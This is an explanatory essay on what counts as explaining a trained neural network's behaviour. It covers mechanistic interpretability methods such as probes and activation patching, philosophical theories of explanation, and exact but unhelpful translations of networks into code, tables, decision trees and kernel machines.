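# What counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, and the role of symbolic program descriptions

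## Trained networks, programs and the question of explanation

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and those numbers, rather than steps written by a programmer, determine how the network recognises a face or continues a sentence. Engineers can copy the trained network, run it and inspect any number in it, and still be unable to say why it gives one output rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes. Much of the field has assumed that such an explanation would resemble an ordinary computer program. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether this is right, and about what a description must do, besides match the network's outputs, to count as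 an explanation.

### Weights, activations and training

The building block of a network is the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, as the lecture slides in Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* set out. A common choice for the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With a single layer between input and output, the whole network comes to

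f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Larger networks repeat the pattern. The nonlinear function looks like a detail, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows in one line what happens without it: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is just another weighted sum. A hundred layers could then do no more than one.

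A network's weights and biases, together called its parameters, stay the same for every input once training is over. Its activations are the numbers that its units produce on one particular input. When two people ask the same chatbot different questions, the weights are identical but the activations differ.

Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one (half the squared difference, for example). A learning algorithm, usually backpropagation, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss over the training examples, makes the change and repeats. A large language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and developers routinely train on trillions of tokens (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). In this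 basic form of training, the loss depends only on outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs by quite different internal routes get the same loss, even if a person could follow only one of those routes.

Here, a network's behaviour means its outputs over a stated set of inputs, so changing the set changes the behaviour being explained. In Zhao's example, a language model copies a name in one family of prompts, and an explanation of that copying does not carry over to how the same model answers factual questions or writes code.

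### Why access to every number is not enough

Researchers who study a neural network know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can change any internal value as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who could see and move each particle in the universe at will. Yet these researchers still lack an understanding of the system as a whole, even though each multiplication in it is clear.

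A neural network's behaviour is hard to explain partly because the network has so many possible inputs. A ten-by-ten image whose pixels are each either on or off can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, and real images are far larger. Nobody can understand a function with that many inputs by going through them one by one.

Tracing a single case in full does not help much either. For any one input, a researcher can write out the complete arithmetic that led to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), calls this the straightforward explanation and acknowledges that it is accurate and complete. But this explanation treats every input separately and is no shorter than the weights themselves. A researcher could work through several billion multiplications to see why a model answered "Paris" to a question about France and learn almost nothing about what it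 will answer for Spain.

Secrecy is a separate problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders can study only behaviour. Publishing the weights would remove that restriction but would not resolve the difficulty described here. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the parallel point about training that designers have full access to the learning process and may still not understand how the network learns.

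### Functions, algorithms and programs

This section distinguishes between functions, algorithms and programs, which people conflate in everyday speech. A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs, and a program is such a procedure written in a particular language. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, gives the example of a professor who teaches a class one algorithm and asks them to program it. Students who don't copy each other write many different programs. Different algorithms can also compute the same function, as mergesort and quicksort do when they sort a list.

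The function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, shows how this bears on networks. One algorithm adds to x the amount by which y exceeds it, or zero if y is not larger. Another adds half the distance between the two numbers to their average. For x = 3 and y = 5, the first computes 3 + 2 and the second 4 + 1. Both always give the right answer, but only the second computes the average.

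Each algorithm also has a direct translation into a network of ReLU units:

Network A: ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Network B: ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so the pair carries a number through the layer unchanged.) On ordinary numbers, comparing inputs with outputs cannot distinguish A from B. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, identify this as a common motive for looking inside networks, because many algorithms fit any given task and success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. They add that behaviour still provides clues, especially where a system breaks down. This is true even of these two toy networks. On a machine whose numbers have a maximum size, B fails first when x and y are both very large, because it has to add them.

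There is no agreed standard for how different two procedures must be to count as different algorithms. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, and concedes that where to draw the line is subjective. The options range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. Sixteen years later, *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a new formal definition, arguing that well-known earlier ones do not properly connect algorithms with the programs that implement them. Which algorithm a network uses therefore depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined.

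### Marr's three levels

The most widely used way of sorting explanations of computing systems comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that understanding an information-processing device completely requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and Marr explains why it adds rather than multiplies by what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and how it combines them, for instance by using Arabic numerals and adding from the right, carrying when a column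 exceeds nine. The implementation level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) updates the example with three realisations, namely Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Marr thought the top level mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers, with no aerodynamics. Starting at the top level has helped explain language models in at least one case, because the training objective is what engineers know best about them. Ku and colleagues describe an analysis by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-4,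 OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. The training objective explains this difference without any study of the network's internals, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level, where they think researchers already know essentially everything. They locate the missing knowledge at the two levels above. This placement is debatable, because multiplying by a table of weights and then applying a ReLU is itself a step-by-step procedure that one could carry out with pencil and paper. In one sense, then, we already have every network's algorithm. Interpretability researchers hope to find a second, more intelligible procedure that the arithmetic carries out. Griffiths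 and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this procedure must be symbolic. Logic and grammar may be very good descriptions, at the computational level, of the problem a network has learned to solve, even if the procedure inside the network only approximates them. They expect networks to fall somewhere between simply implementing symbolic systems and having nothing symbolic about them.

### Reading a value and setting it

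Intermediate values might distinguish networks A and B if their outputs cannot. Both networks contain a unit that computes ReLU(y − x), and on the input (3, 5) both units output 2, so this value does not distinguish them.

Suppose a researcher sets that unit to 0 and lets the rest of the computation run. Network A then returns 3 and Network B returns 4. Setting an internal value and observing what changes downstream is called an intervention. Each result matches the corresponding algorithm. The first algorithm adds only the excess of y over x to x, so removing the excess leaves x. Removing it from the second leaves the average of x and y. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when interventions on a program match interventions on a network, builds on comparisons of this kind.

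Reading activations without changing them can also mislead. Suppose network A had another unit that computed ReLU(x + y) and had an outgoing weight of zero. Setting this unit to a million would not change the network's output. But a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations, would recover the sum of any two positive inputs perfectly from the unit, and a researcher might conclude that the network works by adding its inputs. Zhao makes the general point that a probe may pick up a concept the model never uses.

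In large networks the standard experiment is activation patching. Zhao describes it with a prompt in which some token A is followed by B, and A then appears again near the end, so that the model should predict B. The researcher runs this clean prompt, then a corrupted one in which the earlier pair is altered and the prediction fails, and then the corrupted prompt once more with a single internal state copied in from the clean run. With m as a measure of how strongly the output favours B over a rival token, the score is

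(m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

A value near 1 means that the copied state restores most of the lost behaviour, and a value near 0 means that it restores almost none. Neither result is conclusive, because a state with a high score may not be the only cause, and a low score may just mean that another route through the network does the same job or that the copied value does not fit its new context. Zhao therefore recommends combining patches with other tests: removing the state from the clean run, trying new families of prompts, and patching unrelated states as a control.

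### The compiled-program comparison

Programmers write source code with named variables and often comments for colleagues. A compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that usually lacks those names. Reverse engineers start from the binary and try to work out what the program does and how. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposed that explaining a network is the same sort of work. He compared the network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor that executes the binary, and its activations to the contents of memory. A variable corresponds to a neuron (also called a unit) or to a particular combination of neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's aim as a complete specification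 of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, which is program text written for human readers.

The comparison suggests a way to deal with the enormous space of inputs, since a programmer who understands a page of code also understands its effect on inputs that nobody has tried. It also draws attention to variables. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and Olah says that finding the network's equivalents of x and y is arguably the central task. In a talk the following year, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), he gave an example from an image-recognition network. The weights between two neurons look like an arbitrary grid of numbers. Once researchers know that one neuron responds to dog heads facing right and the other to a dog's head and neck together, they can see that the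 first excites the second when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and in the talk he compared it with the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. He never promised that the result would be short. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so the variables often don't correspond to individual neurons, where one would first look for them.

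The comparison between networks and compiled software has a deeper difficulty. As Olah himself points out, ordinary software goes from a goal to source code to a binary, while a network goes straight from a goal to parameters. Someone reverse engineering a binary knows that a person once wrote an intelligible program, and tries to recover it or something close to it. An interpretability researcher has no such assurance. Training may have produced something with the structure of a program, or something that only behaves like one on the inputs people have tried, and we cannot tell which from the comparison.

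Here, a symbolic program means a procedure written in discrete, named steps and variables, such as code, an automaton or a formula. A description does not explain a network just because it is a symbolic program. A network's own arithmetic can be written as code, and fixed recipes convert networks into tables or trees whatever they have learned. An explanation may not have to be a program either, since the account of GPT-4's trouble with 29 explained something and contained no program for counting. We therefore need to ask which descriptions of a trained network explain its behaviour, and whether they have to be programs.

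## What an explanation is supposed to do

A request to explain a neural network can concern at least four things. The first is a single output, as when a doctor asks why the network labelled a particular scan as cancer. The second is a capability, such as how a language model adds numbers, which covers a range of inputs. The third is a failure, such as a broken product, which an engineer usually wants explained by contrast with the cases that went well. The fourth is why training produced this network when others would have fitted the examples just as well. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. For instance, the account of GPT-4's counting errors did not explain how GPT-4 counts.

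Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to state it precisely, because it determines what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture. Even when the explanandum is settled, philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what would count as explaining it.

### Five accounts and one curve detector

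InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contains units that respond to curved edges. Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI analysed these curve detectors in 2021, and Rabiza describes their analysis in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). The team drew the weights connecting each unit to the layer below, labelled the units, sorted them into families and followed the connections back to the image. They summarised the result in four stages: filters for small edges at one angle feed units for rough line segments, which feed units for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors.

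Suppose the fact to be explained is that one such detector responds strongly to arcs and weakly to straight edges over a fixed set of test images. Two descriptions are available, the four-stage circuit and the complete arithmetic from pixels to detector for every image in the set.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that an explanation is a logical argument whose conclusion describes the phenomenon to be explained. The premises must be true and testable, and must include at least one general law needed to derive the conclusion. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury column first drops and then rises. This follows from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the heat reaches the glass before the mercury. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form, because anyone who knew the premises beforehand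 could have predicted the result.

We can deduce the detector's response exactly from the complete arithmetic, but the arithmetic probably doesn't contain a law. Hempel's example of a law is that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, and his example of an accidental truth is that every member of a certain school board is bald. A general statement about the weights of one network seems closer to the school board example. "Image networks trained on photographs develop curve detectors" would be a better candidate for a law if it held without exception. The four-stage circuit meets Hempel's standard less well than the complete arithmetic, because nobody can deduce a number from it as it stands.

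Two well-known counterexamples, both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, suggest that deduction from laws is not enough for an explanation. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. The law that no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant implies that John Jones, who takes them regularly, will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The philosopher Wesley Salmon remarked that irrelevant facts are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Both problems also arise with neural networks. A researcher can often deduce from a detector's high activation that some line units below it were active, but the detector did not activate them. Similarly, the detector always responds to an arc when someone has set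 an idle unit, one whose outgoing weights are zero, to a million, but the idle unit has no effect on the detector.

James Woodward's interventionist account deals with both cases by tying explanation to manipulation and control. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes explanation on this view as answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Changing the idle unit would have made no difference, so it is not part of the explanation. The four-stage circuit implies that silencing the line units would weaken the response to arcs, which researchers can check. But they can answer every question of this kind more exactly with the complete arithmetic, by changing a number and running the network again. If an explanation only has to make these answers available, the weights are the best possible explanation.

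The "new mechanists", among them William Bechtel, Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, want an explanation to identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. The description of the curve circuit does this, whereas the arithmetic lists a great many operations without grouping them into parts that have roles. Mechanists disagree, however, about how much detail an explanation needs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). Craver called a celebrated model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it left out how channels in the cell membrane open and close. By that standard the four-stage circuit is also a sketch, because it leaves out the detail in the weights. Craver's critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

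Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued that explaining facts means unifying them. In Kitcher's version, a science explains by deriving many facts from a few argument patterns, used repeatedly. A pattern is a sentence with blanks and instructions for filling them, for instance "a detector for curves at angle A draws on line units at angles close to A". If that sentence held for every detector in the family, it would replace a separate explanation for each. "Multiply, add and apply the ReLU" is also a single pattern, and it covers everything the network does. Kitcher can rate this pattern lower because he also wants patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can fill the blanks, and this one accepts any weights. His account has trouble with the direction of explanation, because Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically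 as the reverse, yet the future positions do not explain the present ones.

Bas van Fraassen's 1980 theory makes explanation depend on who is asking. A why-question implies a contrast (why this rather than that?) and assumes what kind of answer would be relevant. A researcher asked why the detector responds to an arc rather than to a straight edge would mention line segments at changing angles. If asked why this detector responds rather than its neighbour, she would mention the angle of the arc. Someone who wants to know what the detector is for needs an answer about recognising objects. Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen places no limit on relevance, so the positions of the stars could "explain" the date of a death for anyone who thought them relevant. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules the stars out, but then it is mostly science, rather than his theory, that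 determines what counts as an explanation.

An account of explanation can give the audience a role without going that far. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, requires an explanation both to depict what in the world is responsible for the thing being explained and to be able to create human understanding. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* also distinguishes explanation from other communication. On Potochnik's view, the complete arithmetic fails as an explanation because no human audience can take it in, while the four-stage circuit succeeds for readers who know what an edge filter is.

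None of these accounts implies that the network's arithmetic is inaccurate. The arithmetic does very well on the accounts based on deduction and what-if questions, which define explanation without mentioning a reader. Mechanists and unificationists want a selection from it. Mechanists want the operations grouped into parts, and unificationists want the cases gathered under a restrictive pattern. Potochnik also requires the selection to suit its audience.

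### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from several of these traditions to define mechanistic interpretability. An explanation belongs to the field if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that samples its outputs, gives it tools or chains its answers together. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is tungsten" refers to a real substance but fails this condition because it skips the steps. It must also be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong.

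These conditions exclude a chatbot's own written reasoning, which belongs to the system, and a correlation between activations and some concept, which supplies no causal chain. But the network's complete arithmetic seems to meet all four conditions, because activations are real, the causal chain has no gaps, and every intermediate number can be checked. The definition does not, and was never meant to, settle which explanations are good.

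Within the definition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways a description can be faithful to a network. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over a given range of data, to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. For example, the procedure "take the average, then add half the distance" is behaviourally faithful to Network A, one of the two small networks for finding the larger of two numbers, because it always gives the same output. But it is not explanatorily faithful. On the input (5, 3), the procedure computes an average of 4, while Network A's three units hold ReLU(3 − 5) = 0, ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. These values would be the same if y were 1 or 2, but the average would change, so it cannot be recovered from the units.

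The example is unusually simple. Most explanations have variables such as "angle of the curve", while the network has thousands of activations, and "closely match" has no meaning until someone decides which translations between the two to allow.

To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, collects about a dozen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, internal consistency and simplicity (which has several competing measures). Fruitfulness is success with data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers the score

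log(accuracy) − complexity

so that nobody can patch it cheaply when a prediction fails. Co-explanation measures how far an explanation ties observations together:

log P(all the observations | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E)

where E is the explanation. Suppose that, according to E, two detectors each respond to half of the images, and always to the same half. A response from either one has probability ½, and so does a response from both. Unrelated detectors would respond together only a quarter of the time. With logarithms to base 2, E earns one bit of co-explanation for the link.

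Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate current methods against the list and find that circuits like the one for curves do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, co-explanation and appeal to general laws. Researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, so an explanation gets no credit when its parts reappear in another task, though such reuse does happen. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, seem to serve many tasks within one model. A weakness of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a long list of separate features, is that some of these features barely affect the output, so researchers can adjust them at will.

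The virtues give a reason to rank the complete arithmetic low, since it is long and each image needs a fresh calculation. They do not yet settle harder cases, because the ratings are the two authors' own judgements and the framework has no rule for weighing a gain in simplicity against a loss of accuracy.

### From "the information is there" to "this is the mechanism"

Explanatory faithfulness is a demanding standard, and most experiments test only part of it. Hu and colleagues compare interpretability with the longer history of neuroscience and distinguish several inferences that researchers often treat as one. These inferences all depend on the choice of measurement. For example, the result of activation patching can change depending on how a researcher corrupts the prompt.

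A successful probe shows only that information is available in a layer. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. The next experiment is to remove the information and see whether later stages change.

If disabling a component changes a network's outputs, the component matters, but its role is still unknown. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream, so it was poor evidence about what the silenced region itself did. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from a language model, later components partly make up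 for the loss, and by different amounts on different inputs. To establish a component's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs and derive which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

Knowing what each component does still leaves open how the components depend on one another. Mice preparing a movement show activity in both halves of a motor area. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return during the delay before the movement. It took both results to show that each half can hold the plan and restore the other. The last question is what stays the same. In language models, the algorithm a circuit carries out has remained fairly stable through training and across model sizes, even when the components implementing it differ. This suggests that the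 right level of explanation can be higher than the components where the search began, and Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis from the start.

Their scheme sets no thresholds, so researchers can't use it to decide when the evidence is sufficient. They can use it to identify claims that were made without completing every stage. For example, if a paper uses the word "mechanism" but its only evidence is a probe, nearly all the stages are missing.

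### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make the stronger claim that a trained network that generalises already contains explanations of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's task is to extract them. They call these ur-explanations, meaning the ideal account of the behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Networks predict new data very well, so their internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world. The same reasoning applies to the researcher's account of the network. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations represent what the researcher says they do, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were wrong.

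A network that succeeds on data it has never seen must have learned regularities from its training data. But these may not be the regularities a person would name, and Hu and colleagues warn that a model may use computations quite unlike the process that generated its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics. An accurate explanation of such a network would be a list of those answers or heuristics.

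They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument supports this less well. Even if success would be surprising without some structure, several descriptions might capture that structure. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person receiving it. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for one true way of dividing up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without regarding one level as the real one, and a division of a network that helps with controlling outputs may be of little use for detecting deception.

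Salmon held that explanations are structures in the world. In that sense every network contains an explanation of its behaviour, even one with random weights, so having one guarantees very little. Readers need an explanation in the sense of a description that somebody can understand, and a network contains only the material from which one might be made. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this gap and call the missing assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no amount of teaching could get across to a person.

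They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and have not yet defined the class of systems it covers. They do suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not grow with the number of inputs. Very different lengths meet these conditions. For a network with a trillion parameters, a length equal to the square root of the parameter count would be a million bits, or about twenty thousand words of plain text, while a length equal to the parameter count raised to the power 0.9 would be about eight gigabytes.

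### The short recipe and the long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that most capable trained networks have a short description, and propose looking elsewhere for understanding. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand this code, but nobody has a comparable grasp of the millions of weights that training produces.

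Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Centuries of instructional books on Go have not produced a comparably short set of rules. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even less compressible, because most of what these networks store is particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. Since understanding seems to require compactness, Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the parts that are compact, namely the architecture, the loss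 function and the learning rule.

This is a good answer to the question of why training produces networks of a certain kind, but a poor answer to the other three. The same hundred lines produce a different network when the data change, and the dataset is large. To work out from the learning rule whether a particular network will misread a road sign, someone would in effect have to carry out the training, and would then have only the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already described artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training history are known, and still asked what it would mean to understand them.

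The compression argument also proves less than it may seem to. A dictionary is full of arbitrary facts that no rule can generate, but anybody can explain how to look up a word in it. A network might likewise combine a lot of stored detail with a short procedure for using it. Hu and colleagues report that circuits are stable across training and model size, which is some evidence that such procedures exist. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an "intermediate language" for trained networks may one day be found, and they propose testing it by whether people can use it to write a capable network directly, without training. Cammarata's team planned a small version of this test, in which they would build their account of curve detection into a new network by hand. Their test covers only one family of units in an image classifier, while Lillicrap and Kording were asking about a whole network.

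## Descriptions that exist for every network

Lillicrap and Kording left open whether anyone will find a good language for describing trained networks, but finding some language is easy. Several known procedures turn a network into a more familiar object, such as a table, a circuit or a decision tree, whatever the network has learned. A description is trivial if a fixed procedure of this kind can produce it for any network, or at least for any network of some very broad type. "Trivial" refers only to how we obtain the description. Many trivial descriptions are perfectly accurate, and a few are informative.

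### Code, tables and circuits

The simplest way to describe a network as a program is to write out its arithmetic as code. This gives a few lines of matrix multiplication and a large file of weights, and the code is exact as long as it rounds numbers the same way as the original. A more elaborate method exactly translates certain transformers, the type of network behind most language models, into RASP, a programming language based on the transformer's operations.

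A lookup table lists the output for every input. It is exact on any finite set of inputs, but it doubles in length with every extra bit of input, so the ten-by-ten black-and-white images mentioned earlier would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows. A table is practical for small problems. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from zero at 113 as a clock does at twelve, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, uses this task to show that a table leaves out how a network gets its answers. One network might have memorised every answer while another calculates them with trigonometry, and the two would have identical tables.

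A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates, each of which operates on one or two bits. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and do all their arithmetic with such gates. Wiring together the gates for every multiplication, addition and ReLU in a network therefore gives a circuit that matches the network exactly, including its rounding errors. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 300 gates, so the circuit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, far more slowly than the table.

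### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch, called a leaf. To turn a ReLU network into a tree, we ask whether each unit is active, meaning that its total is above zero. Once we know the answer for every unit, nothing nonlinear remains. A network with one hidden layer becomes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and zeros elsewhere. This is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs, and it holds throughout the region where the same units stay active. The questions in the tree identify the region, and the leaf contains the weighted sum.

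In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) presented this conversion as an exact equivalence. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) formally proved the equivalence for every feedforward ReLU network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a similar theorem for networks with a single output, and uses the resulting trees as programs for choosing actions.

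Aytekin extends the claim to any activation function, but a network with a smooth, curved activation function needs a tree with infinitely many branches. Any tree that can be written down for such a network is therefore an approximation. Villani and McBurney also find that layers which multiply two sets of activations do not reduce to weighted sums. Attention in transformers does this, so the simple recipe does not cover most language models. Even for ReLU networks, the proof assumes arithmetic without rounding, so the tree and the network running on a chip can differ slightly.

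### Kernel machines

A kernel machine stores its training examples and answers a new query by comparing it with them:

y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

Here K measures how similar the query x is to training example xᵢ, aᵢ is the weight of that example, and b is a constant. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that such models seem interpretable because, with a suitable K, the training examples closest to the query determine the answer.

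Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that networks trained in the usual way have nearly this form. His measure of similarity, the path kernel, is

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change with a small change in each weight. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes would move both outputs in the same direction, added up over training. The theorem holds because each training example pushes the weights along its own gradient, which changes the output for x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. These changes add up to the difference between the trained and untrained networks' outputs for x.

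Suppose a model with a single weight, y = wx, starts at w = 0 and trains on one example, x = 2 with target 6. The weight rises to 3. The gradient of the output with respect to the weight is the input, so the similarity between a new input x and the example is always 2x. If the loss is half the squared error, the error accumulated over training is 1.5. The kernel form therefore gives 1.5 × 2x = 3x, which matches the trained model's output.

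Domingos's result is exact only as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, approaches zero. He argues that real learning rates are usually small enough for a good approximation and leaves other cases open. His proof extends to training on random subsets of the data, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that it also extends to learning rates that vary over time. The conversion needs the whole training history, not just the final weights. Unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, aᵢ and b depend on the query, so no single list of aᵢ values shows which training examples matter in general.

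Domingos thinks that his theorem makes networks much more interpretable, because it shows that their weights are a combination of training examples. The theorem is relevant to the useful question of which examples influenced a particular output. But it applies equally to a network that memorised random labels and one that learned to recognise dogs. For a large network, each gradient has billions of entries, and nobody can tell from them why the network treats two photographs as similar, which is often what we want to explain.

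### Two units and a hundred units

The same method can produce trees of very different sizes. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input and two hidden units. Two units allow four combinations of on and off, but these two are never both on, and they are both off only at x = 0. The tree therefore needs only one test, whether x is above zero. If it is, the output is x, and otherwise it is −x.

This two-leaf tree shows that the network computes the absolute value of x, so a reader can predict its output for any number. The tree also matches the network's internal steps, because the answer to its question shows which unit is active and the leaf gives that unit's value. It therefore has both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, and it seems to be a good explanation by any ordinary standard.

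Now take a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and 100 such boundaries can divide a ten-dimensional space into at most

C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10) ≈ 2 × 10¹³

regions, where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of 100. (The same formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for three lines on a sheet of paper.) Reading one leaf per second would take more than 600,000 years. Nor is this a worst case that hardly ever occurs, because boundaries in random positions reach the maximum. An untrained network can have a tree this large before it has learned anything.

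If this network has one output and uses eight-bit numbers, the five descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Size | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,201 weights and biases, plus a few lines | Yes, with the same rounding |
| Lookup table | 2⁸⁰ rows, or about 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Boolean circuit | Several hundred thousand gates | Yes, including rounding |
| Decision tree | Up to about 2 × 10¹³ leaves | Yes, apart from rounding |
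| Path-kernel machine | One term per training example, plus the history of training | Only as the learning rate approaches zero |

The tree is enormous because it repeats across its leaves information that the network stores once. All the leaves come from the same 1,201 numbers, but this would be hard to notice by comparing two of them. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons in a related type of network can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 40 neurons would be enough for a trillion leaves.

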